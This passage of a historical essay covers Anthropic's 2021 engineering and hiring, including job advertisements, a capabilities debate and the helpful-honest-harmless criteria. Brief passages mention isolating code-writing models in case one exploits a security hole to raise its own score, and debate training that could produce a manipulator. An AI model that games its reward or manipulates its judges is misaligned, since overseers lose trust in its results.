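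The job included security, because a finished model may have cost millions of dollars to make but is a file that fits on an ordinary disk. DasSarma also worried about researchers running model-written code without properly isolating it from the rest of the network.

Generating text from a trained model, which engineers call sampling, requires different software from training. The model writes one token at a time and can't begin the next until it has chosen the previous one. For each token, the processors must read all of the model's parameters, about 103 gigabytes for the largest model. During training, the whole passage is already available, so the processors can handle thousands of tokens together. A good sampling system recovers some of that efficiency by answering many requests at once.

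Askell and colleagues needed many samples from their models. Paid workers made about 6,000 comparisons between models that replied to them live. The words appeared at the speed of the slowest model so that workers could not easily guess which model was which. Deep Ganguli's test for toxic language used 25,000 continuations from each model. The group left its largest model out of one experiment on code because generating the samples would have taken too much computing power.

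### Who did what

Tom Brown led the engineering together with Sam McCandlish, and much of the technical staff helped. Askell and colleagues credit ten people by name for the infrastructure:

| Work | Main people | Others credited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the infrastructure work | Brown, McCandlish | |
| Distributed training system | Joseph | Henighan, Jones, Mann |
| Research cluster | Henighan | DasSarma |
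| Sampling system | Jones, Mann | Joseph |
| Infrastructure in general | | Elhage, Ndousse, Hatfield-Dodds |

Ben Mann built most of the interface workers used to chat with the models. He also led the collection of text and code, having done similar work on GPT-3's training text.

Six of the ten had worked at OpenAI, but only Brown and Mann had both written GPT-3's training software and run its training experiments. McCandlish had helped plan the model's size, and Tom Henighan had worked on the software for testing it. The other two, Joseph and Kamal Ndousse, were not authors on the GPT-3 paper.

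Joseph had meant to become an economist working on global poverty until people he met during an internship at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, urged him to worry about AI. He thought they were crazy, but kept losing the argument. He then spent several years at Vicarious, a robotics company, where one of his tasks was getting a robot to locate objects so it could pick them up. OpenAI rejected him twice. Between applications, Vicarious let him spend half his working time reading safety papers, and he summarized papers for an alignment newsletter. OpenAI hired him on the third attempt, and he had been on its safety team for about eight months when the team's leaders left.

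Joseph learned distributed training at Anthropic from Brown, who had divided GPT-3 among processors. When Joseph was working on a method of doing the same, Brown scheduled an eight-hour meeting and let Joseph watch him write the code. They were in different time zones, so Joseph continued alone while Brown was away, and then they met again. Joseph found that he was good at making models run faster, which was a very valuable skill in 2021 because doubling the speed of a training system is equivalent to doubling the number of processors.

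One experienced engineer could pass on much of what OpenAI had learned about training, but none of the cluster specialists who worked on GPT-3 had come to Anthropic, so nobody could pass on what they had learned about running a cluster. Henighan managed Anthropic's cluster, and DasSarma came from outside AI research to help.

### The people from outside OpenAI

DasSarma had worked with computers since childhood, and by the age of 12 she was helping her parents, both microbiologists, analyse genes. She studied information systems and classics at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, then looked after computer systems for university researchers and at the National Center for Biotechnology Information. After that she built systems from scratch at several start-ups.

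DasSarma's practical experience of machine learning came mostly from a hobby. She wrote a program called Fletcher that monitors online chat rooms and alerts a moderator when a conversation is turning nasty. It ran on her machines in various people's basements, linked by home internet connections. She got her job at Anthropic through a friend, who heard from "Andy" at the company, presumably Andy Jones, that it needed help with infrastructure. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that many machine-learning experiments are simple in concept but "require pretty ridiculous engineering efforts".

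Before joining Anthropic, Nelson Elhage worked at Ksplice on a way to update the core of the Linux operating system without restarting the computer, and later helped start a tool at Stripe that checks programs for errors. In *Transformers for software engineers*, Elhage (2022) described joining the interpretability team about a year earlier, which suggests a start in spring 2021.

The same essay shows how an engineer's habits could carry over to research on language models. Elhage had previously done some reverse engineering, or finding out how a program works without its original code. Elhage compares a language model to such a program, because researchers can watch every number as it runs but want to know what the numbers are for. *Transformers for software engineers* presents a model of GPT-3's dimensions as a short program. The program keeps a list of 12,288 numbers for each position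 in the text. A layer can measure how strongly the list points in some direction and can add to its values, but it can't simply erase the list and start again, a kind of restricted access to data that engineers deal with all the time.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds was researching software testing and verification for a doctorate. He also maintained open-source software and is a Fellow of the Python Software Foundation. Contributing to open-source projects teaches people to track changes, write tests and respond to criticism of their code, which is why he recommends it to beginners. He says it worked for him. These skills mattered at Anthropic, where at least nine people were changing the infrastructure in 2021.

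Jones knew more machine learning than the other three. Besides his research on board games, he had written a tool that automatically sends a programmer's code to remote machines and another that controls the cooling fans on graphics processors. At Anthropic he was central to building the sampling system and helped with distributed training, the toxicity tests, the software for comparing models and the collection of code.

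Jones thought strong engineers could learn machine learning. On a forum for effective altruists, he estimated that someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability would need a few months of full-time work before machine learning was no longer what kept them from getting an engineering job. His colleagues' backgrounds support this, since none of the 24 technical staff in his survey had a doctorate in machine learning. Twelve had doctorates in other subjects, nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Among the other twelve, the most common subject was computer science. According to his recruiting post, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, every engineer at Anthropic in late 2021 had been a great software engineer before going into AI safety.

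That is the company's view of people it had chosen, and it may exaggerate how easy the change was. Joseph had years of experience in machine learning before Brown taught him, and DasSarma said that she did not understand the models as deeply as the researchers did. The division of labour fits this, since all but Jones of the six people who led the work or did most of it had come from OpenAI. Elhage, who mainly worked on interpretability, and Hatfield-Dodds made smaller contributions to the infrastructure.

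### Were these capability hires?

Almost everything these engineers built would have been just as useful to a company that cared only about making stronger models. People in AI safety call such work "capabilities". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people worried about AI should not take jobs that advance the strongest models, because such work leaves less time to make them safe. On this view an engineer's motives hardly matter, because they don't change what the training system can do. When Jones advertised for engineers, a commenter asked why anyone should expect the engineers' work to reduce risk overall, given the argument that OpenAI had increased it.

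Joseph's guess that only tens of people were working on large language models in 2021 makes this worse for Anthropic. He meant that each of them could do an unusual amount of good. But if the field was that small, each could also speed it up an unusual amount, and ten engineers were a large share of it.

Anthropic argues that safety researchers need large models to study. Askell and colleagues wrote that researchers had an excuse for studying alignment in theory or in narrow systems until general and capable AI became available, which it had by 2021. DasSarma said that some behaviour appears only in large models, which universities could not afford to train. Joseph doubts that safety and capabilities are separate, since much safety research depends on advances in capabilities.

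DasSarma accepted that her work might end up helping capabilities more than safety. She also defended it by arguing that if safety-minded people refuse to work at companies that build strong models, only those who want to go as fast as possible will be left. This is a reasonable defence of joining an existing laboratory but a poor one of founding a new one, because Anthropic's founders had just reduced the number of safety-minded people at OpenAI by leaving.

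DasSarma had co-founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a non-profit that lends processors to academics working on safety and helps them share machines that would otherwise be idle. It grew out of a single graphics card in her partner's home computer. The project was valuable to academics who had almost no computing power, but it had nowhere near enough to train a model with 52 billion parameters.

The first year's experiments give the company some support because, as in the later RLHF experiments, someone with only small models would have reached the wrong conclusion. Training preference models on public data before training them on just 500 further comparisons helped models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones. The prompt of imaginary conversations reduced toxic replies to toxic openings much more in large models, and this larger effect appeared at about 12 billion parameters.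 The prompt also made small models worse at writing code but improved the two largest.

These results justify training the 13-billion-parameter model better than they justify training the largest one. All three effects were visible by that size, and stopping there would have cut the computation for the series by about three-quarters. The paid workers didn't rate the largest model clearly above the next largest. Askell and colleagues blamed this on hurried workers with little training, which matters to anyone who relies on human judgement to keep AI safe. The largest model did make the trends more convincing, since an effect that shows up in only one model could be an accident.

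The year's interpretability research needed large models even less, since much of it was about models with one or two layers. The smallest model in the December series, with four layers, took about one four-thousandth as much computation as the largest. DasSarma pointed out that the people who discovered induction heads were trying to understand models rather than improve them, but the group could find and explain induction heads in very small models.

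The code models are the most awkward case for Anthropic, because a company that wanted to sell a programming assistant would have trained the same ones. After the main training, the researchers trained versions of the models on another 100 billion tokens of Python. They used these versions to check, among other things, whether the prompt harmed a model's ability to program, which is a fair question for safety research. Joseph had studied code models at OpenAI because it frightened him that a model that can write code might one day help to improve itself.

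Askell and colleagues conceded part of the objection, writing that their comparisons of how different training methods scale might help others improve capabilities "without regard for safety". But they thought that nobody could make such systems safer without understanding them.

Anthropic released neither a product nor its largest model in 2021, so its engineers did little that year to give others access to powerful AI. The company still had the training system and the people who understood it when it began to sell models. When Joseph took over the team responsible for the main stage of training, it had five members. By May 2024 he managed more than 40 people, who trained the Claude models that Anthropic sold.

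## What did the job advertisements ask for, and whom did they exclude?

In the summer of 2021, Anthropic had 17 staff and no office, and its researchers were maintaining its supercomputer themselves. Chris Olah described the company's vacancies to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), a podcast interview released that August. He said the three jobs it most needed to fill were outside research, two for engineers and one for a security specialist.

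The infrastructure engineer would keep the computing cluster running. Olah thought a specialist would save researchers more than an hour for every hour worked. Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on the cluster, which sometimes broke down unnecessarily, and he guessed that a good engineer could make it at least 10% more reliable. On a cluster costing $20 million a year, that is worth about $2 million. He wanted people who knew Kubernetes, a program for managing software across many machines.

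The second engineer, whom Anthropic called a systems researcher, would work out how to divide very large models among processors. Few organisations had done this, so Olah did not expect applicants to have done it. He looked for experience in improving the efficiency of hardware or distributed systems (programs that run across many machines), and thought the right person could learn machine learning on the job.

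The security job seems to have been hard to fill. Some candidates had one narrow speciality, while others had become managers and wanted to lead a team, but Anthropic needed one person who could do a bit of everything. A colleague called Ben, presumably Ben Mann, was covering the work but was not an expert. One unusual task was to isolate models that write code, in case a model in training found a security hole and used it to raise its own score. By June 2022 Nova DasSarma was responsible for both security and the computing systems, according to 80,000 Hours.

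Anthropic also wanted machine-learning researchers and engineers, and a data visualisation specialist to help with interpretability. Olah said that hiring for operations, public policy and various research jobs would be slower until 2022. By October, catherio (2021), almost certainly Catherine Olsson, was telling the Women in Machine Learning mailing list about a residency programme and openings in research engineering, machine-learning systems, infrastructure and societal impacts.

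### Why Anthropic wanted engineers

The fullest account of what the company wanted in its first year is *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, which Andy Jones posted on 23 November 2021 to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk, and to the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Anthropic's safety work lacked "aligned engineering talent" more than it lacked researchers or operations staff, and that several other safety organisations had told him they felt the same.

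He explains that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, people worried about advanced AI could do little more than predict what might go wrong. GPT-3 was far from dangerous, but it might already have some of the faults of later systems, so researchers could look for those faults by experiment. The experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size.

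Jones was recruiting, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But Olah's account of researchers having to look after the cluster supports him, and Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute in March 2022 that the company was still very short of engineers. People in AI safety had said for years that the problem was an emergency, but a self-taught web developer on LessWrong felt the unspoken message was that only exceptional programmers in the right place could help. Anthropic lacked a particular kind of engineer, though plenty of people wanted to work in the field. About 500 had just applied to a machine-learning boot camp run by Redwood Research, another safety group.

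### Two requirements and a test

Jones based his requirements on the engineers Anthropic already had. Applicants had to be great software engineers and easy to get on with. He called these two traits hard requirements and listed others that were welcome but optional:

- experience with distributed systems
- experience with numerical systems, meaning software that does heavy calculation
- caring about AI safety and thinking about it a lot
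- being comfortable reading current machine-learning papers
- expertise in a scarce speciality such as security, data or social science

Several of his colleagues had only one of these traits, or none. A degree was not on either list.

Jones suggested that readers unsure whether they were good enough ask themselves if they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in it. His example was PyTorch, a collection of ready-made code that researchers use to build and train neural networks. Outsiders can propose changes to it, called pull requests, which its maintainers review and then accept or reject. Jones chose this test because it was very close to what he and his colleagues did all day. He also encouraged people who could reach that standard with another month or two of effort.

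In 2017, Dario Amodei advised OpenAI applicants to take a recent paper and build the model it described, which shows whether someone understands the research. Jones's test checks whether someone can find their way around a huge program that other people wrote. Experienced software engineers do this for a living, but many doctoral students never have to.

Anthropic's standard still excluded many working programmers. One reader, a self-described average programmer with more than five years' experience, asked how to reach it. Jones had recommended a guide by 80,000 Hours, but this reader thought it was for people who had never worked in software. Jones had meant to publish advice on acquiring the skills alongside his post, but found it much harder to write than he expected.

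Jones tested people he met with the library question and the prompt "Tell me your thoughts on AI and the future." To pass, a person had to give a nuanced and carefully considered answer to the prompt.

### Engineers who do research

The advertised job titles mattered less than they appeared to. Jones wrote that Anthropic advertised for security engineers, infrastructure engineers and research engineers because that is what such people call themselves, but that it was really looking for very good software engineers, ideally with deep experience of something the company lacked. Olah made a similar point about the separate advertisements for researchers and engineers. He said people inside the company called the person they wanted an "ML generalist", someone who would do either kind of work if it moved the research forward.

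Jones expected engineers to doubt this. In many research organisations, researchers write a rough prototype and engineers then have to clean it up. He thought this put good engineers off engineering jobs, so they applied for research jobs instead and did badly because the interviews didn't test what they were best at. With large models, he argued, even a first prototype needs serious engineering. He gave some examples:

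- The first two authors of the GPT-3 paper, Tom Brown and Mann, are both engineers.
- Some of Anthropic's purest engineers had spent weeks studying how models improved during training and trying changes to their design.
- One of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the rules by which programs on different machines call each other.
- The new recruit who had most excited his colleagues was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby, presumably DasSarma.

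Jones picked these examples to persuade engineers to apply, but the lack of a sharp division seems to have been real. The interviews were an exception, though. Anthropic's *Join the team making AI safe*, its careers page in July 2025, says that the company interviews engineers and researchers differently because candidates tend to have a lot of experience in one or the other. All technical hires get the same title, Member of Technical Staff, but engineers do much better if they apply as engineers. Jones's warning about research interviews suggests that Anthropic already had separate interviews in 2021.

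In *Resident*, an advertisement from April 2024, Anthropic also promised that staff work as a "single cohesive team" on a few large projects. Its advertisements in January 2026 used nearly the same words. It is uncertain whether this wording dates from 2021, but one paragraph of the 2024 advertisement probably does, because it lists the same seven pieces of earlier research, in the same order, as Anthropic's launch announcement of May 2021.

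Olah said in 2021 that Anthropic wanted to unite its work on scaling, interpretability, human feedback and effects on society in one close team. The staff chose a shared research agenda in long group discussions, rather than each pursuing their own. They also did more pair programming, in which two people write code together, than at any other organisation he had been part of. Olah found this delightful. Researchers who wanted to run independent projects, as many academics do, would have had good reason not to apply.

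### Was the test fair?

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Jones repeatedly used the word "great" in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* without defining it, and that there are many ways to be a great software engineer that have nothing to do with machine-learning libraries. Jones replied that he had kept the description broad on purpose. He said that he and other engineers in AI safety had tried hard to define great software engineering exactly, but had lost sight of the whole in the details. He thought the library test was the best description of skills that are hard to put into words.

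That is a fair defence of the test, but applicants had to imagine taking it, and confident people will probably imagine doing better than modest ones. Another reader objected that an applicant can't propose a useful change without already knowing the library well enough to see what is wrong with it. This reader suggested that safety organisations publish one or two difficult practice problems, so that people could find out how good they were by trying.

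The optional traits may also have mattered more than Jones's post implied. Someone asked how there could be a shortage of software engineers when they seemed to be the majority at effective altruism meetups in the Bay Area and Boston. Jones answered that many didn't know Anthropic needed them, that the company wanted "very, very good" engineers, and that most lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems. Both kinds of experience were on his optional list. An engineer could get a job without them, but Anthropic was evidently struggling to find people who had them.

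The sharpest objection was to the question about AI and the future, which a LessWrong reader thought would favour people who speak well. The reader argued that other technology companies have more money and better interviews, so they hire the good programmers and reject the fluent people who can't program, who then apply to Anthropic.

For example, suppose 100 fluent people are looking for work and 50 of them program well. If other companies hire 40 of those 50, only 10 of the remaining 60 are good programmers, so a fluent applicant's chance of being one falls from 50% to 17%. Publishing the question makes the problem worse because applicants can rehearse an answer.

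Jones replied that the test was for engineers to apply to themselves, "and that's as far as it goes." He declined to discuss the real interviews because that would help people prepare for them. His first point doesn't quite fit his post, in which he said he asked people he met both questions. But the objection is serious only if a good talker could be hired without having to program, which seems unlikely. By 2025, at least, candidates in Anthropic's programming interviews had to write, run and debug code while sharing their screens. The company also asked them what motivated them.

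The second question more likely favoured people who already spent their time reading about AI risk. It is less clear whether applicants had to agree with Anthropic. Jones wrote that "aligned" engineers were in short supply, yet he listed caring about safety as optional. When a reader asked whether Anthropic would want a great engineer who was sceptical about the alignment problem, he said yes, but added that such an engineer might not want to work there.

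Olah explained more clearly why shared beliefs mattered even for running a supercomputer. He said that excellent engineers are rare, and that one who cares about the mission is more likely to join. He also thought that, because the company's teams work so closely together, it would be unhealthy if the researchers cared about safety and the engineers did not. Neither reason rules out hiring a sceptic, but a sceptic would have been an awkward colleague on such teams, and with so few staff Anthropic could hardly have kept sceptics apart from everyone else.

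### How close to San Francisco?

Jones gave different answers about remote work. He told one reader on LessWrong that "in-person is required" and promised to add this to the advertisements in the new year. When another reader, from Ukraine, asked about working remotely from abroad, Jones said it was possible but unlikely for the foreseeable future, and that Anthropic sponsored visas. For those who could not move, he suggested Cohere, another company that builds language models.

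He was more flexible on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he wrote that staff had to spend at least 25% of each month in San Francisco. Anthropic slightly preferred people who could be there full time, but a candidate's promise could easily outweigh that preference.

| Date | Who described the rule | What staff had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2021 | Olah | Be able to move to San Francisco eventually, for most jobs |
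| November 2021, LessWrong | Jones | Work in person |
| November 2021, Effective Altruism Forum | Jones | Spend at least 25% of each month in San Francisco |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Come to the office regularly, which for a few distant staff meant one week a month |

The two answers from November are compatible if "in-person" meant that nobody could work entirely from home. A quarter of a month is about a week, and distant staff were still coming in for about a week each month in 2025. *Resident*, a copy of an Anthropic advertisement on an investor's website in July 2024, gives the same figure, with staff in one of the company's offices at least 25% of the time. So the more flexible answer is probably accurate, and people who saw only the LessWrong version may have given up too soon. An engineer in Boston could perhaps have managed monthly trips, but someone in Kyiv would have needed a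 visa first.

Jones admitted that the rule "certainly loses us some talent" but said that so far the benefits to the company's culture seemed to justify it. He also said that most of the difficulty with remote colleagues came from time zones, which suggests that Anthropic could have let more people work from elsewhere on the American west coast with little difficulty.

Readers' comments suggest that the rule excluded some engineers who had not failed Jones's test of ability. One experienced engineer, an effective altruist who wanted to do this work, was raising a child, could only work part time from home, and did not apply. Another wrote that these jobs all seemed to require living in particular places.

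### Could newcomers get in?

The residency in Olsson's October message was one way for people from other fields to join Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Daniela Amodei recommended it to people with a strong background in a technical subject fairly close to machine learning. She said Anthropic had done well with people who were already accomplished in other fields.

The April 2024 advertisement gives more detail, though the terms may have differed in 2021. Residents spent six to twelve months working with mentors and might get a full-time job afterwards. They needed a strong grasp of Python, linear algebra and calculus. They also had to be able to implement basic deep learning ideas and have significant experience in research or software engineering. The strongest candidates would have published results in another field or done substantial engineering work.

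This helped physicists who wanted to change careers far more than students starting one. None of the 26 people known to have worked at Anthropic in its first year can be identified as a resident, so it is unclear how many residents it had, if any. Most of the physicists who worked there that year already had experience in AI and did not need a residency.

Students usually enter a company through an internship. OpenAI had hired some doctoral students who first came as interns, but Anthropic told applicants in both 2025 and 2026 that it offered no internships. If the policy was the same in 2021, a promising student had to reach the existing staff's standard elsewhere before being hired. Anthropic had a practical reason to avoid interns that year, because 17 people were building training software from nothing and had little time to supervise beginners.

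Many of Anthropic's staff had started outside machine learning, so those who knew a subject gave their colleagues short courses on it. Someone who understood transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, might explain them at several levels, including an introduction for the operations and policy staff. Newcomers could also learn through pair programming.

In March 2025, Anthropic opened a larger route for outsiders, the Fellows Program, which pays engineers and researchers to work on safety with an Anthropic mentor. Anthropic has since said that more than 200 people have taken part. It designed the program mainly to help mid-career technical professionals move into AI safety, much as it had used the residency to bring in people from other fields.

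### Half with doctorates, half with experience

On its July 2025 careers page, Anthropic wrote that about half of its technical staff had a doctorate of some kind and about half had worked in machine learning before. *Shape how AI meets the world*, the November 2026 version, instead states that about half had no previous experience in machine learning. Both versions mention brilliant colleagues who never went to college.

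These figures describe a much larger company, so they can't be used for the first year. Jones's survey of 24 colleagues is better evidence for doctorates, and his count of twelve gives the same share, half. No comparable count exists for early staff with machine learning experience, but their share may have been well above half in mid-2021, when most of the staff had come from OpenAI, and then fallen as Anthropic hired more software engineers.

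The published figures also don't give the overlap between the half of the staff with doctorates and the half who had worked in machine learning. The share with neither could have been anywhere from zero, if nobody had both, to half, if everyone with a doctorate had also worked in machine learning. An applicant with neither could therefore have been typical or very unusual.

Anthropic told such people to put independent research, a good blog post or contributions to open-source software at the top of their résumés. Jones's research on board games, which he did alone before he joined, is an example. But such work takes free time, and people with little of it are at a disadvantage even if nobody asks about their degrees.

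### Friends, forums and mailing lists

Anthropic first hired largely through people who already knew each other. If all thirteen members of the founding cohort were still there when Anthropic had 17 staff, they made up about three-quarters of the company.

Most later recruits came from outside OpenAI, though they could still hear about jobs through friends. DasSarma did, and she is the only one of these outside recruits whose route to the company is reasonably clear. Jones also encouraged word of mouth, asking readers who knew a great engineer to find out whether that person could write a pull request for a major library and, if so, tell them to apply. One software developer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked a few friends about the job, and one of them decided to apply.

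Anthropic also advertised where effective altruists were likely to see it. It used the movement's own forum, 80,000 Hours, and LessWrong, where many people share the movement's concern about AI. Daniela Amodei said in 2022, without giving numbers, that some employees identified as effective altruists, especially those worried about AI's long-term dangers, while others cared more about current or imminent harms. Jones's reply about the meetups suggests that the movement had supplied plenty of interested programmers but too few with the right experience.

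The company also advertised outside the forum. Six days after publishing his forum post, Jones sent it to the Women in Machine Learning list and invited people who were unsure about applying to write to him (Jones (2021), *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*). The list's web page shows only 32 views, though that probably leaves out members who read the message by email.

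Even there, Anthropic reached people who thought in terms familiar from effective altruism. A member who answered Olsson's message in October had already applied to be a research engineer and wanted to work on problems that were large, neglected and solvable. Effective altruists commonly use those three standards to choose a cause.

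## What did the staff from policy, philosophy and social science do?

Anthropic advertised mainly for engineers in 2021, but at least four of its first-year staff had come from policy, philosophy or the study of the brain. A fifth, Liane Lovitt, worked on policy questions, though it is unclear what she had done before. The contribution statement of the December 2021 alignment paper gives them very different amounts of credit:

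| Person | Background | Previous post | Credit in the alignment paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack Clark | Technology journalism, then policy | Policy director, OpenAI | Expertise and advice |
| Amanda Askell | Philosophy (Oxford and New York University) | Research scientist on OpenAI's policy team | Definition of alignment, design of the interface, training of testers, first comparisons of models |
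| Deep Ganguli | Electrical engineering and computer science, then computational neuroscience | Research director, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI | Experiments on toxic language |
| Jackson Kernion | Philosophy (Berkeley) | Not established | Improving the tests and finding testers |
| Liane Lovitt | Not established | Not established | Support and comments, but not an author |

None of the five is known to have a social science degree. Ganguli's first degree would have suited an engineering job, so he is included here more for his work than his training. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists Kernion among Berkeley's alumni. Andy Jones found two philosophy doctorates in his survey of 24 colleagues, probably Askell's and Kernion's.

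Ganguli was at Stanford when GPT-3 came out in May 2020, and the results worried him because they gave no sign that progress was slowing, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025). In February 2021, he and Clark published a paper with Alex Tamkin and Miles Brundage on the effects of large language models on society. Clark wanted to hire Ganguli, who joined Anthropic that year.

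### Why two OpenAI researchers wanted social scientists

Askell finished her doctorate in 2018 and joined OpenAI's policy team that November. According to the encyclopedia entry *Amanda Askell*, her thesis was about ranking worlds that contain infinitely many people. Some plausible rules for ranking them cause trouble for many ethical theories. Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell*, a profile for a talk she gave at Harvard in April 2019, lists her topics at OpenAI as responsible development, cooperation and a safety technique called debate. The talk was about whether competition could lead AI companies to cut corners on safety.

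Two months earlier, Askell and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI's safety team had published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They considered teaching an AI system what people value by asking people many questions. If the answers are bad, the system learns the wrong values, however good the software is. People have biases and often lack the knowledge a question requires. To judge whether an injury was medical malpractice, for example, someone may need to know both medicine and law. Other questions take more thought than anyone has time for.

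One proposed remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In Irving and Askell's example, one system suggests a holiday in Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport but can easily follow the exchange.

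Irving and Askell hoped that the best way to win such a debate would be to give true and useful answers. But they saw that a prejudiced judge may reward the debater who plays to the prejudice, in which case training would produce a skilled manipulator. They guessed that debate would improve the decisions of judges above some level of ability and worsen those of weaker judges. Researchers can find that level only by running experiments on people, not by improving the software.

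The AI systems of 2019 could not argue about values in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters as well as the judge. These experiments need no machine learning, but they do need someone who can design a careful study of human behaviour, and most AI safety researchers had no training in that. The paper invited psychologists, economists and political scientists, among others, to apply. In *AI safety needs social scientists*, the announcement on OpenAI's website, Irving and Askell added that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists for this research. It is unclear whether it hired any.

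### Helpful, honest and harmless

By 2021 Anthropic had models that could hold a conversation, so researchers could study how people judged a real AI instead of a person standing in for one. They first had to decide what the testers should look for. Askell's paper with colleagues credits her with the criteria, which defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

An appendix to the paper gives the reasoning, and it reads like philosophy. It describes alignment as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way, a subject close to that of Askell's thesis. An assistant is maximally aligned with a person if its only desire is that the person's desires be fulfilled, but it may still do the wrong thing because it is mistaken about what the person wants or about the world.

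The words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" overlap more than they seem to. If harm is never in a person's interest, and failing to do what is in someone's interest always counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same requirement. Honesty also follows from them if people value it. Askell and colleagues kept all three because active harms, withheld benefits and false statements are easier to spot separately in practice. They considered a fourth word, "handleable", for an assistant that accepts correction and carries out instructions as people intend them.

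This analysis also separates conflicts within one person's interests from conflicts between people. An honest answer may hurt the feelings of the person who asked for it, but if all three requirements come down to that person's interests, there is in principle a best answer. When one person wants help with a bomb to use against others, there is no such answer, because the people involved want incompatible things. The definition doesn't specify whose wishes should count or how to combine them. Askell and colleagues acknowledged this, and warned that others could twist the three words into something Orwellian.

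The definition was still precise enough to use. Askell drew the first version of the chat interface and helped build it. It showed testers two replies, and they usually had to pick the more helpful and honest one. Askell found and trained the testers and ran the first comparisons between models.

Testers preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time, and Askell and her colleagues suspected that the testers were hurrying. The results were a practical example of the problem Askell and Irving had described in 2019.

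Kernion helped improve the written tests, which consisted of about 200 pairs of replies, and the model had to prefer the better reply in each pair. The researchers found it ironic that the models scored best on honesty, because the same models made things up in conversation. The tests partly rewarded accuracy and modest phrasing. Whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker knows, which a fixed list of good and bad replies can't take into account.

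### An example: the test for toxic language

Ganguli's main experiment took a lot of judgement to produce a single number for each model. A separate program scored the model's 25,000 continuations of unfinished sentences from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ruder or more hateful text. The number was the average of those scores.

Without correction, toxicity rose steadily with model size. The scores formed two clusters, one near each end of the scale, and larger models produced more text in the toxic cluster. The prompt of imaginary conversations shifted text back towards the harmless cluster.

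The first measurements exaggerated this improvement. After completing the sentence, a model with the prompt would often generate the user's next message too, typically a cheerful thank-you. The polite words lowered the score by more than the effect Ganguli was trying to measure. He fixed this by preventing the models from writing the marker that opens the user's turn.

The models with the prompt also received a request to complete the sentence in a non-toxic way, while the plain models received only the opening, so some of the improvement may have come from the request rather than the conversations. The scoring program also has faults, since people often disagree about what is toxic and such programs can be biased when scoring text about minorities. Askell and colleagues acknowledged these faults and treated the result as a baseline for better methods.

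### A policy argument with experiments in it

Clark and Lovitt played small parts in the December papers but much larger ones in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, February 2022). It was Anthropic's first paper in which policy and technical staff built a single argument together. Clark wrote the first drafts and most of the case about companies and governments. Ganguli ran the experiments and wrote the paper with Clark and Dario Amodei. Lovitt, one of three people named as core research contributors, suggested how to present the argument to policymakers.

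The argument is that scaling laws make it safer for a company to invest in a bigger model because they predict its average performance. But the company can't use them to predict what specific things the model will be able to do. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

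Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for one day than for a season. Part of the jump may also come from the marking. An answer counts only if every digit is right, so a model that gets each of three digits right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability:

p × p × p = p^3

If p, the model's accuracy on a single digit, is 43%, the model scores 8%, and if p is 93%, it scores 80%. A fairly steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like a sudden new ability. That would make the jump less mysterious, but a company that watched only the final scores would be just as surprised.

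In one of the new experiments, Ganguli tested how well Anthropic's models could predict whether a defendant would commit another crime, which the researchers thought nobody should use a language model to do. Ganguli gave the models short descriptions of defendants from Florida and compared their predictions with those of COMPAS, a program that makes the same kind of estimate and that journalists at ProPublica had found inaccurate and racially biased. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the description mentioned race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. For COMPAS the ratio was 1.92, although its false alarm rate was higher than the model's for both groups.

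Nobody had designed the models to do this. A developer could sell a system with such an ability without knowing about it, and a customer might be the first to find it. Askell advised on this experiment.

A second experiment shows why companies would build such systems anyway. Without special training, the models predicted how people would rate films, and the predictions improved smoothly with model size. The largest model's typical error was 0.94, slightly better than a strong simple method at 0.98 but much worse than the best specialised system at 0.82. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, about 15,000 times as many as Anthropic's largest. A company could use the same kind of calculation to decide whether a product was worth building yet.

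Ganguli and colleagues therefore expected many more organisations to build large models. Nine models of GPT-3's size or thereabouts had already followed it, from companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The paper recommended several responses:

- Governments should give academics subsidised computing power.
- Developers should attack their own models to find faults before release, and publish their methods.
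- Companies should try new forms of oversight, such as board members who represent civil society.
- Governments should monitor what AI systems can do and support outside audits.

Anthropic was helping to bring about the situation the paper warned of, and it stood to benefit from the claim that small models can't reveal the dangers of large ones. The paper's forecast of more and larger models was still right.

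### Did Anthropic bring these people closer to the experiments?

OpenAI had let its policy staff do technical work. Clark and Askell were both authors of the GPT-3 paper and the paper that introduced CLIP, an image-and-text model. Askell and one other person tested whether readers could tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. To that extent, Anthropic continued its founders' existing practice.

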